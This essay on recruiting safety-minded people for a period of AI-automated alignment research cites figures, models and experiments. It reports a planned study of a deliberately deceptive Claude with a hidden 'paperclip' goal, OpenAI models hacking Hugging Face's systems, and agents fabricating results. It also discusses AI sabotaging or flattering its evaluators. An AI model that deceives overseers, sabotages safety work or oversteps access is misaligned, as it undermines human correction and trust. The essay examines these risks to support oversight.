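# Staffing frontier labs and governments with safety-minded people for the period of automated alignment research

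## The argument and its background

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI systems have begun to do part of this research. If they come to do most of it, a good deal may depend on the people who set their tasks, judge the results and decide how a lab or a government responds. One argument about how to prepare concerns who those people should be and how early to recruit them.

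An experiment that Anthropic was planning in 2023 illustrates the work. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that the research scientist Evan Hubinger wanted to build a version of Claude, the company's language model, that would deceive its users. Its public goal would be something like answering helpfully without doing harm, but its private goal would be to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger's team would then train the model with a standard method that rewards the kinds of answer people prefer, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, warned him not to assume that it would, since training might remove a crude deception simply because it was inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but noted that if the deception vanished, his team could not tell whether they had just failed to build a good enough deceiver.

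An alignment study involves coming up with an idea, writing and running the training code, scoring many answers, and interpreting the results. AI systems can take over any of these tasks. "Automated alignment research" means that AI systems do most of the work, from running experiments to proposing ideas. The main limit on AI labour, the research work that AI systems do, is computing power, whereas the limit on human research is the number of capable people.

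### Why labs plan to use AI to make later AI safe

Ajeya Cotra set out the reasoning in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. Cotra was then a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since become Coefficient Giving. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She said that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve relying increasingly on AI models, as they improve, to make later models safe. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI has a similar goal of having an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

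The case for the plan is mostly about speed. Cotra thinks that once AI has automated AI research and development (R&D) at the leading lab, progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might happen in a year or two, or even in six months. Human researchers working at today's pace would barely have started studying one generation of models when the next appeared. But the same automation also supplies labor for safety research. She compares this to cars, which made drive-by shootings possible but also gave the police cars. She adds that a big part of safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, the kind of work models are best at, and that her friends who get large speedups from AI are safety researchers. She hopes early systems will help humans align and control the next generation, which will then help with the one after.

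Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised the concern that someone who asks an AI to align itself does not know whether it is helping or sabotaging the work. Cotra agreed that this is a huge obstacle but did not think it was unique to alignment. A model with hostile goals would also have reason to do bad work on defences against bioweapons if it wanted to keep that threat in reserve. In her version of the plan, researchers do not trust the models at the outset. They combine alignment methods with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and control techniques, which aim to get useful work out of a model while limiting the damage it could do if it were hostile. They rely on the models' output only as far as these tools justify. Having humans check everything will slow the work down, but they may give the models the power to take over if they stop checking.

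### The critical window

All of this needs a stretch of time in which it can happen. The critical window is the period in which AI can do much of the research but humans can still correct its course. Some authors, Cotra among them, call it "crunch time". She told 80,000 Hours that the plan makes sense only on certain conditions:

- AI systems must become capable enough to change safety research before they become uncontrollably powerful or create unacceptable risk.
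- People must be able to notice that the window is near.
- The window must last at least six months or a year, even if nobody slows development drastically.

Cotra described some worlds in which these fail. A system might cross a threshold of generality and become wildly superhuman within days or weeks, and people would probably not notice until it was too late. Abilities might also arrive in an unlucky order, with models superb at making later models learn more efficiently but poor at everything else, including safety research. A lab's progress would then accelerate for months while it could not use its AI workforce for any protective work, until the narrow systems happened to find a design that improved very fast.

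She has little faith in benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to score their models, as warning signs. When models reach the top of one benchmark, researchers write a harder one. Even a perfect score on the present set would not convince her that a model could threaten the world. She would rather know what share of a lab's code changes AI systems both write and review, because that shows how much humans already defer to them. The clearest signal would be a lab noticing that it discovers things faster than it used to, though she called that signal very late.

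Nobody knows how long the window would be. Cotra spoke at one point of 12 months, two years or six years, while Wiblin, summarising her view, wrote "perhaps a year or less". (She guessed that AI would outdo the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer in the early 2030s.) The window's length is also partly a matter of choice. Cotra would like to see a one-year transition stretched to ten years or more, and would rather AI progress inch forward than stop for a long time and then jump. During the window, labs would move as much AI labour as they could from building stronger AI to protective work. If the plan fails, she thinks the most likely reason is that labs never moved much of that labour.

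The period of automated alignment research ends badly if humans lose control of AI systems. It can also end in a handover, when humans let AI systems make most research and safety decisions without checking each one. A lab might decide to hand over based on good evidence, or it might do so gradually, without ever deciding to, because checking has become too slow.

### How far automation has gone

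One published measure, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a research paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is much easier than running a research programme, and evidence of what AI contributes to actual frontier research comes mainly from the labs.

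In September 2026 Anthropic released figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI R&D is performed by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and where the computing power goes. The first measurement, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. AL5 is full autonomy, which according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* would require the system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

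By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels. Anthropic was therefore assessing its own work with its own model, and if Claude misjudges its part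 in the tasks, the error affects the whole index. The 26% also covers AI R&D in general, of which safety work is a small part (about 6% of the computing power in one July week), so it is weak evidence of how much alignment research Claude leads.

OpenAI posted an update on its own pursuit of automated research in early September 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI said in the update it had paused some training of its models after finding that they had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has also said it is making strong progress towards the AI researcher it wants by March 2028, though this too is the company's own assessment.

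A later set of figures comes from METR, an outside organisation, and covers only Anthropic. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's broader judgement that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had put their own speedup at up to 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual does not make the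 whole company faster by the same factor.

METR measured the pace of progress, so its report cannot confirm the 26%, but it does support the general picture of heavy use under human direction. Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training.

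Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

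These findings bear on Cotra's condition about warning. Anthropic sets thresholds for how much AI can speed up its research before stronger precautions are due. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" also seemed to have been crossed, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If she is right, the late, clear signal she described in 2025 has already come from at least one lab.

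### The five premises

The argument about staffing starts from this situation and uses three more terms. A safety-minded person takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously and is willing to act on that concern at work. A trusted person is safety-minded, competent to judge the matter at hand, and likely to act well when doing so requires sacrifice. Institutional weight is the ability to change what an organisation does, through formal authority, reputation, allies or the threat of leaving.

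1. AI will supply most research labour in the window. When a lab can run tens of thousands of capable research agents, one more human running experiments has a low marginal value, which is to say that he or she adds little given the people (and agents) already there.
2. Some decisions will stay with humans. Among them are which questions the AI labour goes to, whether a result is sound enough to rely on, whether to delay a model, and when to hand over. Anthropic describes a future of this sort, in which efficiency keeps rising while humans keep control of the direction. It places itself on that path, according to The Decoder, and says that human review of code has already become its bottleneck.
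3. The quality of those decisions depends on who holds the posts. The evidence will often be ambiguous and the time short, so two people with the same report in front of them may decide differently, and a good decision changes nothing if the person who makes it lacks the institutional weight to carry it through.
4. Labs and governments will not fill the posts well by default. Labs compete on speed and hire accordingly. Governments are short of technical staff, and Cotra remarked that enforcing a rule on how labs divide their computing power would take deeply technical regulators, whom the United States does not really have.
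5. Recruiting now improves the odds. People need time to get hired, learn the work and earn a reputation, and a window of a year leaves almost none for that. Cotra's advice was to start early on whatever has a long lead time. She was thinking of stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment; the premise applies the same thought to people, and so to field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on AI safety.

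Anyone who accepts all five should care less about how many alignment researchers there are when automated alignment research begins, and more about who holds a fairly small number of positions.

An invented case shows what one of those jobs might involve. Some months into the period of automated alignment research, several thousand AI agents at a lab have been working on deception in its next model, and they report a training method that removes it. The model passes every test, though other AI agents wrote most of the tests. The lab wants to start using the model for its own research in a week, and the head of the alignment team has to approve that. She knows that the results would look the same if the training had taught the model to hide its deception better. She could approve the model now, or she could have a few hundred agents attack the result, using computing power that another team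 has booked. She could also ask for six weeks for her own staff to rebuild the main experiments by hand, though a rival lab is perhaps a month behind. She would have to persuade the head of research to accept that delay, and he will want to know whether she has found anything wrong with the model, which so far she has not.

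## How much human headcount matters to research output

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions for alignment research than researchers to pursue them, a shortage familiar to most people in the field. While the shortage lasts, adding a researcher increases research output. The first premise of the staffing argument is that the shortage eases once AI supplies the labour, so one more human running experiments adds little.

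Research takes judgement as well as execution. Execution is writing the training code, running it and scoring the answers. Judgement is choosing the question, deciding whether an experiment really tests it, and deciding whether to believe the result. The same person usually does both, and before AI agents there was little reason to count them separately. Premise 1 is about execution, so whether headcount as a whole becomes less important depends on how execution and judgement combine.

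An online post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two ways human and AI research might combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and only the total done by humans and AI matters, with AI doing more of it. In the multiplicative model, human experts manage AIs as they would graduate students, and the better they understand the subject, the more they get out of the AIs. A year of research experience is nearly worthless in the additive model, but may be worth ten times as much later in the multiplicative one.

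### A small model

A formula somewhere between the two makes the difference easier to see. Let E be the execution available to a research group and J the judgement, each measured in full-time people. Output is

Y = 2EJ / (E + J)

This is the harmonic mean of E and J. If they are equal, output equals their shared value. If one is far larger, output approaches twice the smaller, because a group that can run any number of experiments can still use only as many as its judges can choose and assess.

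A group with ten people's worth of judgment and ten of execution would have an output of 10, and one more person on either would raise that by 4.8%, to 10.48. If AI then increased execution a hundredfold, to 1,000, output would not quite double, reaching 19.8, and no further increase in execution could push it past 20. At that point, one more person on execution would add about 0.001% to output, while one more on judgment would add 9.9%.

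If people and AI were instead perfect substitutes at both tasks, the group would have 1,010 interchangeable workers, split evenly between the tasks, and one more person would add about 0.1% to output whichever task they worked on.

| Case | E | J | Output | One more executor adds | One more judge adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| AI executes, people judge | 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 | 0.001% | 9.9% |
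| AI also supplies some judgement | 1,000 | 50 | 95.2 | 0.005% | 1.9% |
| AI and people interchangeable at both | 505 | 505 | 505 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The numbers are invented, but the general shape fits the gap between the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves and the much smaller one that METR found for the company. One would expect a gap like that if AI speeds up some tasks and the others hold everything back. (One would also expect it if the staff were simply flattering themselves.)

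The model's result depends on its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes above 1 and complements below 1, where the scarce input caps output. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 1/2. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the same value to represent strong complementarity between technology and human skill, and contrasts it with an elasticity of 5. If the formula uses 5 and AI does the execution, one more judge adds 0.24% to output and one more executor adds 0.1%, so it hardly matters which to hire. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61 for the tasks that make up AI research. At that value, one more judge adds 9.5% and one more executor adds 0.005%. The advantage of hiring judges therefore holds at elasticities well below 1 but mostly disappears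 at those well above it.

However, the elasticity between execution and judgement is a guess. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) have to treat all human researchers as a single quantity in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately, so that economists can distinguish between these groups.

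### From fewer executors to fewer people

In the model, AI does not inherently make people less valuable. Adding ten judges nearly doubles the group's output after AI, compared with a one-third increase before it. If the ten people who used to write the code can learn to judge, the group gets that gain without hiring anyone.

Tadepalli's model gives a more general version of this. He treats AI research as a large set of complementary tasks, of which AI can do a share α, and he lets L human researchers move freely among the tasks. (With half the tasks automated and an elasticity of 1/2, his formula is the harmonic mean again, apart from a constant.) However abundant AI labour becomes, output cannot exceed

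L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 0.61, automating half the tasks puts the ceiling at about six times what the people could produce alone, and automating 90% puts it at about 370 times. But the ceiling is also proportional to L. Twice as many researchers means twice as high a ceiling at any level of automation short of complete, which is hardly a case for caring less about headcount.

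That result assumes that every researcher can take on whatever work AI can't do, which Tadepalli himself gives a reason to doubt. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and uses it to argue that many copies of a weak AI don't amount to a strong one. The same argument probably applies to people, so ten people with mediocre judgment may not match one person with good judgment.

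The staffing argument therefore needs another premise to get from "executors matter less" to "the number of people matters less". Two premises could fill this gap, and the first is that there are few judging posts. If a lab has one head of alignment who approves the use of a new model, a second person who could do the job has nothing to approve. J then changes only when someone better takes the post or the lab creates another one. A head whose judgement is 10% better raises output by 9.9%, the same as an eleventh judge would have.

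The other possibility is that one good director can do the work of many, because giving a well-chosen research question to ten thousand agents takes no more work than giving it to ten. If J depends on the best judge in the group rather than on the sum, adding another judge helps only if they are better than the current best, in which case they improve everything the agents do.

Both seem plausible for choosing directions but much less so for checking results, because reading a result closely takes hours, and ten people have more hours than one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the capacity to check results "human verification bandwidth" and treats it as the scarce input once execution is abundant. Code review, for example, is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. To the extent that judging means checking, the model supports hiring more people, provided they can check well.

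### Evidence from automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test of premise 1 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to what the user believes) and jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request). For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and submit the model for scoring on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified any method that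 damaged the small model's general abilities.

The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

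In its summary, Anthropic highlights the result on deception, where the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans. The human figure averages six researchers' proposals, while the automated figure averages only the winning methods from several runs. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at a much smaller 20%.

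Chen and colleagues don't consider even that a direct comparison. The humans could not iterate on their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores is bound to overstate how well that method works. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than the 28 humans. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for dividing the work so that a human chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents find many promising methods, and humans refine them. This reading seems right to me, and it is enough for premise 1. Even if a human with a week to iterate would have beaten the agents, few labs would pay someone to try 150 half-hour variations by hand.

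Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. They suggest that current automated researchers may not need guidance from experienced humans, which would weaken the rest of the staffing argument.

But that guidance was about method. People had already chosen the ten faults to study, the benchmarks to use and how much lost ability was too much. In the model's terms, they had supplied the judgement in advance by building it into the scoring. Chen and colleagues picked these faults partly because public benchmarks could measure success, and they warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. If nobody knows how to measure a fault, the agents have nothing to optimise.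 The experiment therefore widens premise 1 a little, because inventing a training method now looks like execution whenever a good score exists, but it leaves open who can tell whether the score is good.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Yet over the preceding months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier produced the intervention figure, which leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The figure also counts correcting a file path the same as discovering that an agent has been answering the wrong question, so it shows that agents still need human help but not how much of that help requires judgement. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what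 the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

### Which alignment work resists automation

Alignment research may not be automated in the same order as the rest of AI research. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorts alignment research into four categories, based on how easily the output can be checked, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task draws on. He wrote it in March 2026 for a team that does research and advises on grants.

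- **A, specified technical execution:** running a benchmark suite on a new model, or implementing a published protocol. Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months.
- **B, open-ended technical work within one field:** designing a new test for sycophancy, or working out what some feature inside a model represents. AI was making quick but uneven progress here.
- **C, formalisation:** turning a vague worry into a question someone can answer, such as defining deceptive alignment (roughly, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals) precisely enough to test for it. Africa expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive, with no step change within 18 months.
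- **D, conceptual and strategic judgement:** deciding which directions deserve the effort, or whether the evidence as a whole justifies trusting a model. He suspected AI would take this over last.

Based on the model, he advises the field to stop funding implementation capacity, put its grants into B and C, and invest heavily in senior researchers with good taste, because good direction-setting becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. He also favors hiring "tons of high-taste people", though with low confidence. This would still add headcount, but for research taste rather than implementation.

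The evidence behind categories C and D is weak, as Africa acknowledges. It comes mainly from conversations with researchers and from the fact that nobody claims to have automated such work. Researchers on three of the five agendas he looked at reported that they hadn't yet found the right precise questions, which suggests that more coders wouldn't help them much. His forecasts for well-specified work already look cautious in one respect. He thought scoped mathematics might lag behind practical machine learning by 6 to 12 months, and gave the best model's score as 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a corrected version of that tier. Those problems were already precisely stated, so the score is little evidence about C.

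Premise 1 should not cover executors who can do work that AI agents can't. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to apple-picking robots, and note that several prominent researchers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If the robots can reach only so high, adding a thousand more won't get the apples at the top. Africa reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts lack of taste first but also calls smart executors a key labour bottleneck. Executors who can rescue an experiment after agents have failed are scarce. The 0.001% figure applies to people doing work that AI can already do.

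I also think Africa's advice has a drawback that the model leaves out. People learn to judge research partly by doing it. One commenter on the additive and multiplicative post found language models useful only for questions the commenter could almost answer already, because wrong answers were easy to spot only then. If the field stops funding implementation, it may have fewer good judges of research in five years, which would matter a lot if the critical window opens in the 2030s but little if it opens next year.

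### If AI learns to judge

Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

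Anthropic picked moments when the human was known to have done badly, so 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64% itself. Choosing a next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to work on, where Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people. But it suspects that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

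In the model, the case for hiring human judges weakens quickly as AI supplies more judgement. If AI adds the judgement of 40 people to that of the ten humans, output rises to 95, and one more human judge adds 1.9%, about a fifth of what one added before. If AI raises J to 1,000 as well, one more person on either input adds 0.05%. At that point, neither the number of people nor their skill as researchers makes much difference to output.

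One person who replied to the additive and multiplicative post doubts that the human supervisor's knowledge will be a bottleneck for very long, and expects labs to be limited instead by whether they can use more powerful models without risking catastrophe. The respondent therefore recommends working on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, over gaining expertise in one's favourite problem. If that is right, human judges of research are valuable for only a short part of the critical window.

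All of this assumes that AI judgement is as good as it looks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI systems built from the same data and training may make correlated mistakes, so an AI judge can share the blind spots of the AI it judges. The model would count such a judge in full, with no discount for shared mistakes. A human judge who adds only 0.05% to output could still be the only one in a position to notice that the rest is wrong, but that is an argument about the quality of decisions, not research output.

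### If computing power is the limit

The model so far also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Adding it as a third input, C, in the same form gives Y = 3 / (1/E + 1/J + 1/C). With E at 1,000 and both J and C at 10, one more judge adds 4.7% to output, half as much as before. If C is 2 instead, one more judge adds 1.5%, and doubling the computing power adds 71%.

Economists address whether experiments limit research this tightly when they debate whether labour, including AI labour, can substitute for computing power. More thinking, by humans or AIs, might make up for fewer experiments if researchers design experiments more carefully or learn what they need from small ones. It might not, though, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas at scale.

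Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well computing power and staff substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the labs' mix of the two changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. A strong shift towards the cheaper input would imply that they substitute well, and this method gave an elasticity of 2.58. They then counted experiments near the size of the largest current models, which become more expensive as models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

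So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what one counts. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab in every year spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI that year, with 90% of R&D computing power going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would bias the result only if the true ratio changed, but it is hard to be confident about the ratio when estimates differ so much.

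Newer work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive, and two of them write in a note published by METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It adds that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop progress if automation advances quickly enough, which fits the steep rise of Tadepalli's ceiling as α grows. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used in experiments.

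These papers are about AI research in general, and alignment research may need less computing power. Each trial in Chen and colleagues' main experiment took half an hour on one chip. But they expect alignment research to need more in future, because some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and studying those would take many long runs. Labs also have little idle computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, about 85% of the chips freed in the training work it analysed went to other models.

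If computing power turns out to be the limiting factor, a safety team gains most from more of it. Someone who could persuade Anthropic to double the small share of computing power that safety work gets might do more for the team's output than any number of new researchers, and wouldn't need to run or judge experiments.

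## Choosing research questions and judging AI-produced results

A safety team with more computing power still has to decide what to run on it and whether to believe the results. The second premise of the staffing argument is that people will still make these decisions after AI takes over the execution. That could happen because AI makes them badly, because nobody can tell whether AI makes them well, or just because the lab requires a human signature, which someone can give without judging anything.

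### One project, step by step

Suppose a lab's coding model sometimes hides its own failures by reporting that a job is finished when part of it is broken. Someone on the safety team assigns several hundred agents to study this instead of, say, whether the model can recognise a test. If that was the wrong choice, a more useful study goes undone, and nothing in the project will reveal the mistake because the agents answer only the question they were given.

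The team then has to define success. It collects 2,000 coding tasks that the model usually fails and counts how often the model's closing report admits the failure, which is 60% of the time at the start. But the team can only use tasks whose outcome it can check, and it is most worried about long jobs where nobody knows the right outcome. A training method that taught the model to admit failure on short, familiar-looking tasks would score very well even if the model still hid its failures on those long jobs, because the measure doesn't include them.

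Errors are easiest to find while experiments are running. If a job crashes, or test data leaks into the training set, another agent or an engineer can rerun the code and see what happened.

After two days the agents report a method that raises the admission rate to 97%. The model may have become more honest, or it may now confess to everything, including on tasks it did perfectly. Researchers can test the second explanation in an afternoon by trying the model on tasks it gets right, but they will take the result at face value if that explanation doesn't occur to them.

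Finally, somebody has to decide what the lab may do with the result. Since the model now admits its failures, a manager proposes that engineers stop checking its reports. If the 97% doesn't carry over to long jobs, the engineers will miss the evidence, because it will be in the reports they no longer read.

### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents do nearly all of a research project except choose the question. They worked with two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. One team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was studying the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was studying how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of prediction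 model. Each team wrote its central question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments, to produce a publishable paper. Members of the original teams graded the results.

The agents reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

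Both agents started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own early ones. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches on artificially altered data and dropped all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The paper's grader called the argument a kind of "proof by example".

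Neither agent seems to have cheated. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, and the supervising agent caught each one. The remaining negative results were reported honestly, but the tests were too weak to support them. A conference would reject a paper with this flaw, but in alignment research, a lab could approve a model based on the finding that "we looked for deception and found none."

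The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human graders. But the AI reviewers listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the humans rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, even though none of the fifteen rounds of self-review produced an acceptance.

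Two questions are limited evidence about what AI can do. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given the prediction question, so the result probably isn't a quirk of one model. But stopping too early looks like a fault that further training could fix. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

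The experiment is more informative about what it takes to notice a bad result. The graders had spent months on the same questions, but a lab running thousands of agents will rarely have a reader with that experience for each project. The experiment also helps explain why agents did so much better in Chen and colleagues' study, where people had decided in advance what counted as success.

### Why some results are harder to check

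Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, examines this problem in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he also presented at Anthropic in April 2025. He considers AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He first assumes that the AI is not trying to deceive anyone, because its work can still mislead. The AI might flatter its evaluators or exploit a flaw in the scoring, or the evaluators might not know how to judge its work.

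People can evaluate work by its content or by how it was produced. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a physicist might check the derivations, while someone else might look at who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused and the second process-focused, and notes that most real evaluation mixes them. A researcher reading a colleague's draft usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. She has less reason to think so if an AI wrote it, so the same draft may need a closer reading.

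AI can help people judge AI-produced research, an approach called scalable oversight. People might split a difficult evaluation into smaller ones, or listen to AIs debate the work's merits. Carlsmith leaves open how far this can go. A giant team of average online gig workers would probably struggle to assess new research in string theory, even after splitting up the task and hearing AIs debate it. When evaluating the output isn't enough, people have to use the AI's behaviour on work they can check to predict its behaviour on work they can't. They can do this by running behavioural experiments or using interpretability to look inside the model.

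How conclusively people can judge a result depends on the kind of research. Some alignment work aims only to improve a metric, such as how often a model gives in to users' beliefs. Much of the rest is what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research. As in biology or physics, researchers have to interpret their experiments, but they can test an interpretation's predictions with further experiments. Conceptual alignment research can't be tested this way before people need to rely on it. They have to judge it by thinking and arguing, and they never get to see the answer. Carlsmith's examples include threat models, overall strategies and safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

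Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work because people have a poor record of judging it, as the persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. The last two of Africa's four categories, formalisation and strategic judgement, are mostly conceptual. The boundary between conceptual and empirical work can move. Researchers used to study deceptive alignment mainly through argument, but they can now test some hypotheses about it. A project can also cross the boundary partway through. In the invented project, the agents' experiments were empirical, but no experiment had shown whether the manager could safely stop checking reports on long jobs.

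Carlsmith's confidence in empirical research rests on the record of the sciences, which took many years and a lot of repeated work to build. Individual judgements are much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers may agree more about whether a result is true, since they also judge novelty and significance, and agents can repeat experiments quickly. But a lab with a one-year window may still have to act on something closer to a single committee's verdict than to a settled scientific consensus.

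### If the AI may be deceiving its evaluators

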